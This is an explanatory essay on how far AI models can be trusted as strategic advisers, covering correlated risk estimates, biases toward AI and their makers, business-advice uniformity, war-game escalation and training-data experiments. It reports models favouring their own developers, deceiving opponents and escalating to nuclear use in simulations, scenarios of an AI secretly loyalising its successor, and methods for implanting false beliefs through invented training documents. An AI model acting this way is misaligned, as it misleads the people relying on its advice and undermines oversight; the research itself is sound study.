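A minister who has to rely on judgment can ask several AI advisers and see whether they agree. AI advisers agree much more closely than human experts do on the chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something comparable. This would be reassuring if each adviser had worked out its answer separately, but they may all have learned it from the same writing, or from developers with similar aims, in which case the minister is getting only one opinion.

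### One question, 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each model gave a probability, a range it was 90% confident in, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. The models could not search the web. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and used its average answer at the default setting for the main comparison.

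| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Each model's five answers were averaged, while each researcher answered only once, which makes the models look a little more alike by comparison. Judging by how much a model's answers varied between runs, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers'.

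More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Newer models' estimates were no higher, but they varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones.

Reasoning effort barely changed the estimates, but more effort widened the ranges around them. Compared with medium effort, maximum effort raised the top of the 90% range by 2.7 points, and turning reasoning off lowered it by 1.5. Chinese models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but the overall differences among regions could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

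In 88% of answers the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Another 10% named competitive pressure, 1% named failures within organizations, and almost none named malicious use. The 88% is a share of answers, not the probability that models gave to loss of control. A model that gave loss of control 40% and each of the others 20% would name it every time. The general may still notice that an AI-enabled coup fits best under malicious use, which models hardly ever chose. But the question was about the fate of the whole species, and many coups would not threaten the species.

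### Echo, training or shared reasoning

The obvious source of the agreement is published discourse. Kauk searched the models' explanations for words such as "survey", "expert" and "forecaster", and 18% contained at least one. This measure is crude because a model can repeat a published figure without mentioning the source, or mention experts in support of a figure it reached some other way. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the way developers align their models.

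Copying researchers' answers would not by itself produce such narrow agreement. A model that gave each answer as often as the researchers did would say 0% on one run and 50% on another. Post-training may be part of what pulls the answers toward the middle. Developers generally want measured answers on contested subjects, and a human rater might mark down both 0% and 70% as extreme, whereas 10% sounds serious without sounding alarmist.

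The models may also have weighed the same arguments and reached the same conclusion. All of these explanations predict narrow agreement, so the study can't distinguish between them. Comparing models before and after post-training would help to do that, and so would training a model without the published estimates.

Some of the findings don't fit the idea that models simply repeat an average opinion. A model that repeated the survey's median would answer 5%, or 16% if it repeated the mean. If every model repeated the same average, expensive and cheap models would give the same estimate. Kauk suggests that more capable models may have begun to understand what AI systems can do, but says the data don't show it. A more ordinary explanation is that larger models retain more of the specialist literature on AI risk, where high estimates are common. A developer may also give its expensive models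 different post-training from its cheap ones.

The reasoning result is also ambiguous. If a model recalls its estimate and then generates more ways things could go wrong, the top of its range will rise while the estimate doesn't change. The same would happen if the estimate were sound from the start.

Some weak evidence comes from two informal polls run with a tool from the software company Opper, which lets users question many models at once. In one, a user asked 49 models for the chance of a catastrophe from AI at or beyond human level, and wanted their own reasoning rather than someone else's estimate. The site summarizes the answers as 10% to 20%. Several models cited expert surveys anyway. Grok 4 gave 10% both as its own estimate and as the median of the 2023 survey, although the median answer to the question Kauk used was 5%.

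In the companion poll on Opper, the user told models to build their own mathematical model and banned expert estimates at every stage. The median rose to 21%, and the answers ranged from about 1% to 64%. The highest answer came from DeepSeek V3.2, which had given 10% to 20% in the other poll. If published figures had kept the answers close together, removing them should produce roughly this wider spread.

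Another explanation is that most of the models multiplied a few probabilities of their own, such as the chance that advanced AI arrives, that its goals are wrong, and that this ends in catastrophe, and multiplication magnifies differences. Multiplying three probabilities of 40% gives about 6%, while multiplying three of 85% gives about 61%.

Some of the answers did not come from the calculations printed beside them. Grok 4's factors multiplied to 7.8%, and it reported 12% after adding a term it did not work out. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and reported 7%. The lowest answer, from GPT-5.5 pro, was an arithmetic mistake. Its formula was 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over 30 years, and its own inputs give

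H = 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ × 0.05 × 0.2 × (e⁹ − 1) / 0.3 ≈ 0.27.

That makes the risk about 24%, but the model put H at 0.01 and reported 1%. Any of these answers would have looked like a derivation to a minister who received it.

The wording of the question also matters. Opper's *What is your p(doom)* asks specifically about superintelligent AI, and three of five models chose 26–50% while the other two chose 1–10%. Kauk used a single wording, so the 10% figure may be less stable than its narrow spread suggests.

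### How many opinions is that?

Whatever the source of the agreement, a simple formula shows how much it is worth. Suppose n advisers estimate the same quantity. Their errors have variance σ² (the average squared error, if they don't lean to one side overall), and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent advisers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

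m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 241 models and a correlation r of 0.5, m is 241/121, or about two. Adding more models would barely raise m, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of AI judges.

The correlation of 0.5 is only illustrative, because measuring r on this question would require knowing the right answer. The narrow spread between models is no guide to it, since an error they all share moves every answer by the same amount. If the shared error were typically as large as that spread, 4.6 points, r would be 0.5. If it were typically 10 points, r would be 10²/(10² + 4.6²), or about 0.83, and the 241 models would count as about 1.2 independent opinions.

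*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on questions with known answers. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models' unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, but unanimous answers from equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right. The panel's majority vote was no more accurate than its best model.

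Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings.

Forecasting is closer to what the minister needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

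The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models copy a common source. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two careful forecasters who separately give an event a 70% chance will both be off by 0.7 if it doesn't happen. Such bad luck correlates the errors of any good forecasters. But all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and luck is a less likely explanation for that.

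Consulting AI models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, so a minister who switches to better models may also get less independent advice.

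Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity buys so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one method of reading the internal activity of 15 open-weight models, the correlation between two models' acceptance of false claims was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accepted 10% of false claims, that difference would reduce the share both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate would reduce it more. In the pairs actually tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activity it rose slightly.

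Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking about each claim and its opposite separately. If two advisers each agree that a pause would raise the risk of a coup and also that it would lower it, they share a mistake. But the method can't detect when both consistently get the direction wrong, because their answers look the same as if both were right.

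### Leanings toward AI and its makers

A shared error about AI itself would matter most here, and there is evidence of one. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. The researchers don't call this result a bias, because there is no correct rate to compare it with and AI may well be a good choice.

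Two tests used questions with known answers. The first paired American salary records for AI jobs with records for other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state and year. Changing only the job title to the AI-related one raised the models' predicted salary by about 10%, while the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more. In the second test, the models overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programs award, by about 28% more than for neighboring computing programs. All 11 models erred in the same direction on both tests, so averaging their answers would not have removed the error.

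This seems to conflict with the finding that models predict advances in AI too late. Perhaps they learned enthusiasm about AI as a career along with outdated information about what AI can do. The study doesn't test policy advice, so it can't show that a model would advise a minister to speed up AI development.

Research on models' attitudes is older. In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa (2025) surveyed seven models from the era of GPT-4 and Bard about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). According to Trabelsi and colleagues, the models' answers were more positive than people's.

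A model's stated attitude may not predict its choices, however. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, had eight models from 2024 rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on various tasks. All eight rated the human experts higher. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, with the outcomes, and had them bet on one of the two predictors. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human, and several were much better at spotting the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm. Larger models were less prone to this. A minister who wants to know whether an AI adviser favors handing work to AI should therefore look at its recommendations in particular cases as well as its general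 statements.

Models also differ in how they treat their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own company's controversies than of other companies'. The study found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. When asked whether an accusation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's model said no and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own data. Each point was arguable, and the favoritism became clear only across thousands of answers. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended it.

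Using several suppliers does help here, because a government deciding whether to regulate an AI company, or to buy its weapons, can also ask a rival's model. It helps less with interests that all the companies share. In Opper's *Should we pause the development of AI?*, six models from six developers all voted no. They gave much the same reasons, mainly that no one could enforce a pause, that less responsible developers would get ahead, and that medicine and science would suffer. All six developers sell AI, so they all have a reason to prefer this answer. But critics of a pause have published the same arguments many times, so the vote doesn't show that post-training had any effect.

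Models' answers change with the question. Another Opper poll asked how high the risk of catastrophe would have to be for a worldwide freeze to be better than continuing. Of 47 votes, 46 were for a level of 10% or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 voted against a pause in the other poll, but in this one they chose thresholds of 0.1–1% and 1–10%. The 10% risk that models typically state would meet nearly all the thresholds chosen in this poll.

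These answers don't have to contradict each other, because the threshold question assumes a freeze that works everywhere, while most objections in the other poll are that a pause would not work. Still, a minister who asked only one of the questions would find near-unanimous support for a position that the answers to the other question cast doubt on.

The threshold poll also contains a clear case of recitation. GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek V3, from rival developers, both chose the strictest option and justified it in almost the same words. Those words closely follow the Wingspread Statement, a 1998 declaration on environmental policy.

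### When repeating the experts is good advice

Even if the models' 10% only repeats other people's opinions, it may be good advice. Someone who asks whether a bridge is safe is usually better off with the engineers' opinion than with a theory the adviser worked out alone. Most of what people know about medicine or the climate comes from trusting those who have studied it.

An average of experts has a further advantage. Whatever the true value t is, the estimates xᵢ of a group with mean x̄ satisfy

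average of (xᵢ − t)² = (x̄ − t)² + variance of the xᵢ.

The mean of a group's estimates always has a smaller squared error than the members' estimates have on average, unless they all agree. The AI researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 points. A minister who consulted one of them at random could expect a typical error of at least 23 points, even if the researchers' mean was exactly right. An adviser that gave the mean instead would serve the minister better.

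Expert opinion can also support a recommendation. If the people who have studied alignment most closely disagree sharply about whether anyone will solve it in time, a country that races ahead accepts a serious risk, which is a reason to slow down. Because this argument depends on expert disagreement, an adviser that makes it should change its advice if the experts come to agree.

The defence depends on the experts knowing more, and on this question it is unclear who does. AI researchers know a great deal about how AI works, but they have no more experience of a transition to advanced AI than anyone else. Kauk cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of the risk differed about tenfold. An adviser that defers has to choose whom to defer to, and that choice may affect its answer more than any argument it gives.

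Published opinion also goes out of date. The survey answers are from 2023, before the fast progress that most forecasters failed to predict. That progress is a reason to ask the question again, though it doesn't necessarily mean the risk is higher.

An average also leaves out the reasons for the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and found that 82% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% of those on jobs. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects countermeasures to keep up with dangerous AI, as they have with earlier technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy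 argues that no one can guarantee control of a system that modifies itself, and that there will be no second chance.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the example shows how a single figure can hide disagreement. Suppose half the experts put the risk at 1% and the other half, the pessimists, put it at 19%. The average is 10%, which none of them believes. Now suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control in a test, and this was four times as likely if the pessimists were right. The minister should then raise the weight on the pessimists' view from 50% to 80%, which raises the estimate to about 15%. To work this out, an adviser needs to know what each side predicted, not just the average. Knowing those predictions would also let it suggest which test to run next.

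The minister could also count the same evidence twice. If the minister has read the surveys and then hears 10% from an adviser that learned it from the surveys, the second 10% adds no evidence. The problem would grow if experts began to take their opinions from models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found no clear sign that models had shifted the human forecasts. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are less likely than most people to accept a chatbot's answer without checking it.

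Deferring to experts helps least when they were answering a different question. The researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated the overall risk from AI, but the minister needs to know how much a slowdown would change that risk when the nearest rival is two weeks behind. No survey average contains the answer. The adviser would have to work it out from the facts of the case, and researchers have tested that ability mainly on business decisions.

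## Does strategic advice change when the situation changes?

Business decisions are a convenient test because companies differ so much. A start-up that will soon run out of cash and a century-old conglomerate should often do different things. In March 2026, Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina reported in Harvard Business Review that language models mostly give such different companies the same advice.

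### Seven choices, mostly one answer

The three researchers had seven leading models make seven either-or choices, listed in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. The models chose whether a company should explore new business or exploit what it already does well, centralize or decentralize, prioritize the short or the long term, compete or collaborate, innovate radically or in small steps, sell something distinctive or a commodity, and use AI to replace workers or to help them. The researchers varied both the company and the wording of the question. Rogelberg's *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026) reports that they ran 15,000 simulations.

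On most of these choices, the models recommended the same option regardless of the company. They favored distinctive products over low costs, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Levina calls this pattern "trendslop" in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* and compares the models to a new business graduate who repeats what is popular. The clearest exception was the choice between exploring and exploiting, where ChatGPT leaned toward exploring and other models toward exploiting.

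Telling the models more about the company made only a modest difference, about 11% according to the newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief. In many cases, rewording the question or asking for pros and cons didn't remove the preference either.

When the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended both options, such as distinctive products and the lowest costs. Strategy scholars distrust this combination because it leaves a company without clear priorities. The minister could get a similar answer, such as advice to slow the AI project while keeping its lead. That advice avoids the question unless it also explains which goal to give up if the two conflict.

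The researchers blame the training text. Business writers use words like "augmentation" and "collaboration" with approval and words like "commodification" and "hierarchy" with distaste, and models pick up these associations.

### When is a steady preference a mistake?

Rogelberg reports that the researchers expected advice based on the details of each situation to vary. That expectation holds only if the right choice varies too. For example, a doctor can consider each smoker's circumstances and still advise all of them to quit.

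An even split between the options isn't a neutral standard either. If putting the long term first is right for 90% of companies, an adviser that always recommends it will be right 90% of the time, while one that recommends each option equally often, regardless of the company, will be right half the time.

Even an adviser that weighed every detail might rarely change its recommendation. In the same example, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the long term. Suppose a company's sales are falling, which is four times as common among companies that should put the short term first as among the rest. The odds drop to 9 to 4, which is a 69% chance that the company should put the long term first. The adviser should be less confident, but if it had to choose, it would still recommend the long term.

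So a shift of 11% could be too small or too large, and a single figure for all the choices doesn't show how the right shift may differ between them. For example, whether a company is a start-up or a conglomerate may matter a great deal to how centralized it should be, but hardly at all to whether it should replace its workers.

The wording may also have favored differentiation. The study contrasted "differentiation" with "commodification", a word few managers would use for their own plans. Strategy textbooks call competing on price "cost leadership", which sounds more respectable. Repeating the test with that term would show how much of the preference was a reaction to the word.

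The most worrying finding is that the models favored the long term even where short-term measures might decide whether a company survived. To show that this is an error, researchers would need cases with known right answers. Suppose a company has three months of cash left. One project would bring a large return in two years, and a smaller one would earn enough in two months to keep the company in business. The smaller project is the right choice, unless a bank agrees to fund the company until the larger one pays off.

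With enough cases of both kinds, a simple score would separate responsiveness from preference:

P(recommends long term | long term is right) − P(recommends long term | short term is right).

An adviser's score is the share of cases where it recommends the long term and is right to, minus the share where it does so when that is wrong, with each share taken out of the cases of that kind. An adviser that always recommends the long term scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin also scores 0. One that recommends it in 95% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong scores 0.55, so it is biased toward the long term but responds to the facts. The right answers would have to come from arithmetic or recorded outcomes, because a test based on experts' opinions would reward a model for sharing them. If the outcomes come from real companies, a model may remember what happened.

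More specific information can reverse a model's advice. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small replication, tested four of these choices in 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When given specific facts about the organization, GPT-4o switched its recommendation and answered directly 98% of the time, up from 72% under generic conditions. The paper suggests that context changes the advice at a threshold rather than gradually. But any forced choice has a threshold. In the example above, the recommendation flips once the evidence is more than nine times as likely for a company that needs a short-term focus as for one that doesn't. The replication also had no right answers to compare against, so GPT-4o may have responded correctly or overreacted to a cue.

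The University of Duisburg-Essen advises executives to have a model argue for the less fashionable option. In the replication, Claude failed to follow such instructions 75% of the time, and GPT-4o failed 27.5% of the time. When told to argue for ruthless competition, Claude kept framing the matter as collaboration. A minister who relied on this advice might get a weak case for the less fashionable option and conclude that no stronger case existed.

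A company's situation also includes its rivals, who react to its decisions. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt to changing conditions, respond to competitors and find a distinctive position. This can be tested more precisely in games, where the researcher decides how rivals behave and can often calculate the best reply.

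### Unfamiliar opponents and uncertain endings

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. After every round, the match ended with a fixed probability, which the prompt stated along with the payoffs. The models began alongside ten classic strategies, two copies of each, and high-scoring players multiplied from one phase to the next.

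The right answer in this game depends on p. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. If matches can go on indefinitely, they last 1/p rounds on average. Always cooperating earns 3/p points, while always defecting earns 5 + (1/p − 1), or 4 + 1/p. Cooperating is better if p is below one half.

The table compares these two scores with how often two of the models cooperated across all their opponents. The real matches had a 30-round limit, which makes little difference to the scores.

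| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini stopped cooperating when cooperation was no longer advantageous. In the tournament with the shortest matches, its numbers grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. OpenAI's model cooperated more than ever in that tournament and was eliminated by the third phase.

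Payne and Alloui-Cros argue on three grounds that the models reasoned instead of relying on memory. The models faced situations that no earlier tournament contained, including matches against other language models. They played in very different styles, although they had presumably learned from the same literature. And in their written explanations, they tracked what opponents were doing and sometimes calculated the odds.

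The first ground is weaker than it sounds, because a memorized rule can work against a new opponent. Tit-for-tat, the most famous strategy in this literature, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so it works against unfamiliar players. Textbooks also include the rule that players should defect when a match is nearly over. The difference in styles could come from post-training, and OpenAI's model seems to have had a habit of cooperating. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end but still cooperated to build trust.

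The best evidence that Gemini was reasoning is a mistake it made. In a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, it wrote that it expected four rounds, when the correct average is 1.33. It then cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. With four rounds to come, cooperating would have been the better choice against an opponent that retaliates. A player reciting "defect in short games" would have defected, so the wrong number probably affected Gemini's move. This is one example from thousands of moves by small models that are now old. Still, if reasoning means changing the answer when the relevant facts change, Gemini passed this test, unlike GPT-4o mini.

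### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

A simulated crisis is harder because players don't know exactly what each move is worth. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention, which could be a lie, and secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

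Deadlines changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight that had a deadline. In a typical open-ended game, it escalated no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically went at least as far as threatening to destroy cities. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with deadlines.

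The models clearly respond to their situation, but the games can't show exactly what they responded to, because each deadline came with its own story. In one, players were warned of the regime's destruction and told that "all options must be considered". In another, they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

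No model ever chose any of the eight actions that made concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may be responsible. A simpler explanation is the scoring, since territory shifts toward whichever side escalates more, enough territory wins the game, and saving lives doesn't count toward victory. An adviser that never suggested a concession would be dangerous in a real crisis, but in this game, as in the business study, giving the same answer every time is a mistake only if some situation called for a different one.

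The games also show how a record of restraint can mislead. In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns and often done less than it announced. On turn 19, Gemini cited this record and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and one of the random accidents built into the game escalated them to full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might "mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still predicted only a threat.

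Gemini's evidence came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover, so it was a poor guide as the deadline approached. The general's adviser could make the same error about an officer who has been loyal for twenty years. If the officer was loyal because he could never have recruited enough soldiers for a coup, his record is weak evidence of what he will do when machines can replace the soldiers.

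Payne modeled the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, which let the players draw on a large literature. Using states with no historical parallel would test whether models can reason about contexts absent from their training. Payne calls that "a different (and arguably less policy-relevant) question", but it is the more relevant one for the minister and the general.

Payne also argues that if Cold War examples had determined how the models played, they would have behaved alike and managed their crises carefully. Instead, they behaved very differently from one another, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. But Payne notes that much Cold War writing treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. A model that repeated that literature might well have used them.

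### How the instructions change the advice

Earlier crisis simulations had also found that models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five models each played eight countries through a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation. The paper also describes a comparison by Jensen and colleagues of seven models across 400 scenarios. Those models differed widely, and were most aggressive when told to act for the United States or Britain.

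In a third study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, models were more aggressive than national security experts facing the same US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed but couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. An adviser should usually give more weight to an opponent's character than to the framing.

Escalation alone doesn't show that a model is reasoning badly, because people escalate too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the models and the human participants chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

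Elbaum and Panter tested how easily a user could change this behavior. They reran a version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral 7B, ten times under each condition. They tried additions of fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800 words. They also tried lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are.

| Change | Effect on the average escalation score |
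|---|---|
| Add a summary of research on escalation | −8% |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing goals against unwanted reactions | −28% |
| Ask for thoughts on how to de-escalate | −57% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | −48% |

Elbaum and Panter find this reassuring. They argue that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature if anyone can restrain a model by adding a sentence.

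The general might be less reassured, because the research summary contained the most information about escalation but changed the model's choices the least. The request that pointed toward a particular kind of answer changed them the most. A staff officer who writes the prompt could therefore change the advice a great deal without changing any facts about the crisis, and a general who saw only the advice would not know.

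A request to think about de-escalation can also express a legitimate goal, and advice should change when the goal does. But lowering the temperature, a randomness setting unrelated to anyone's goals, reduced escalation by nearly half. This is probably because a less random model seldom picks the unusual, violent options.

Mistral 7B had little safety training, and larger models may react less strongly to such changes. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it can't show that the calmer advice was better.

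### When the rules are part of the question

Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the payoffs and the chance that a match would end, to test how well models use such information separately from whether they can discover it. The minister's main difficulty is discovering that information, which this setup doesn't test.

Suppose two national AI projects are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means racing ahead. The match ends when one side gains a lead that the other can never close. The chance of this happening in any given round, p, is high if an intelligence explosion could produce such a lead within months, and low if the side that falls behind can usually catch up. Suppose also that the rival would respond to any racing by racing permanently. An adviser told that p is 10% should then recommend holding back, and one told that it is 75% should recommend racing, but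 no one knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The payoffs are just as uncertain. Let R be what each side gets if both hold back, P what each gets if both race, and T what a side gets by racing alone. Holding back is better if

p < (R − P) / (T − P).

In the tournaments, this threshold was (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one half. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 5, the threshold would fall to one quarter. If racing alone were worth less than holding back together, the game would be a stag hunt, and holding back would be better against this rival at any value of p.

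An adviser that can do this calculation is useful even if it doesn't know the true numbers. It can tell the minister which beliefs would justify racing, and whether better evidence about p or about T is more likely to change the decision. Researchers could also make the games more like the minister's problem by changing the payoffs mid-match, without telling the players, to see how soon each adjusts.

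Even that version would have two players with two moves each, and each player would always learn what the other had done. In the transition, a project might race in secret, a third country might enter, or AI systems might act in ways that neither government chose. A game's designer settles such matters before anyone plays, but the minister's adviser would have to think of them itself. Advice based on a perfect calculation for two countries would still be bad if a third one decided the outcome.

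## Does changing the training text change a model's conclusions?

An AI model may overlook a third country when giving advice because so much writing about an AI race describes only two. Researchers can test this most directly by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's training text leaves out essays about a two-country race. If only that copy mentions a third country, the essays caused the other copy's omission. Comparing models from different companies can't establish this, because those models also differ in size, post-training and much else.

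Telling a trained model to ignore what it has read is a poor substitute for changing its training text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that models don't reliably follow instructions to act as if their knowledge cutoff were earlier, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a measurement in which such an instruction left a 52% gap to true ignorance.

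Removing some of the training text can change a model's conclusion even if the model wasn't reciting that text. A person may also change their mind after reading a good argument for slowing down AI development. The explanation for the change depends on which text the researchers removed. If they removed evidence, the model may have been reasoning from it. If they removed only other people's conclusions and left the evidence in place, the model was repeating those conclusions or deferring to them.

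### Adding documents about how AI behaves

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and varied only what the training text said about AI. One model got about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI, about 9% of the documents, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two got the ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. These showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's, often after considering the alternative.

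The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

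| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra training documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The score fell almost as far on the other set of scenarios, so the model hadn't just memorized the right choices. However, Claude wrote both sets from texts about AI safety, so they are probably similar.

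All four models then went through the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. Surprisingly, the model with extra examples of bad behavior behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. If so, counting the opinions in a model's training text is not enough to predict the finished model's leanings.

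The experiment measured how models act, not whether their strategic judgments are right. The researchers could decide in advance which action was aligned, but no one can do that for the question of whether the minister should slow the AI project down. A model could choose the aligned action in every scenario and still be badly wrong about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. The models were also small, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once.

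When the researchers added the well-behaved examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model's misalignment score was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% it got when they spread a much larger number throughout. A developer can easily choose the text used at the end of training, while outsiders have little control over it. A developer that wanted its adviser to sound relaxed about AI might therefore need to add only a small collection of documents near the end.

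### Implanting a belief

Invented documents can also change what a model treats as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used them to implant false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers then trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

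Besides repeating the claim, the model used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the claim affected its estimates of related quantities, such as what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Putting the false claim in the prompt had similar effects, but the model often gave the claim up when challenged. After training on the documents, it usually defended the claim, even when told that it had just learned something false. Its internal activity for the claim also resembled its activity for true statements.

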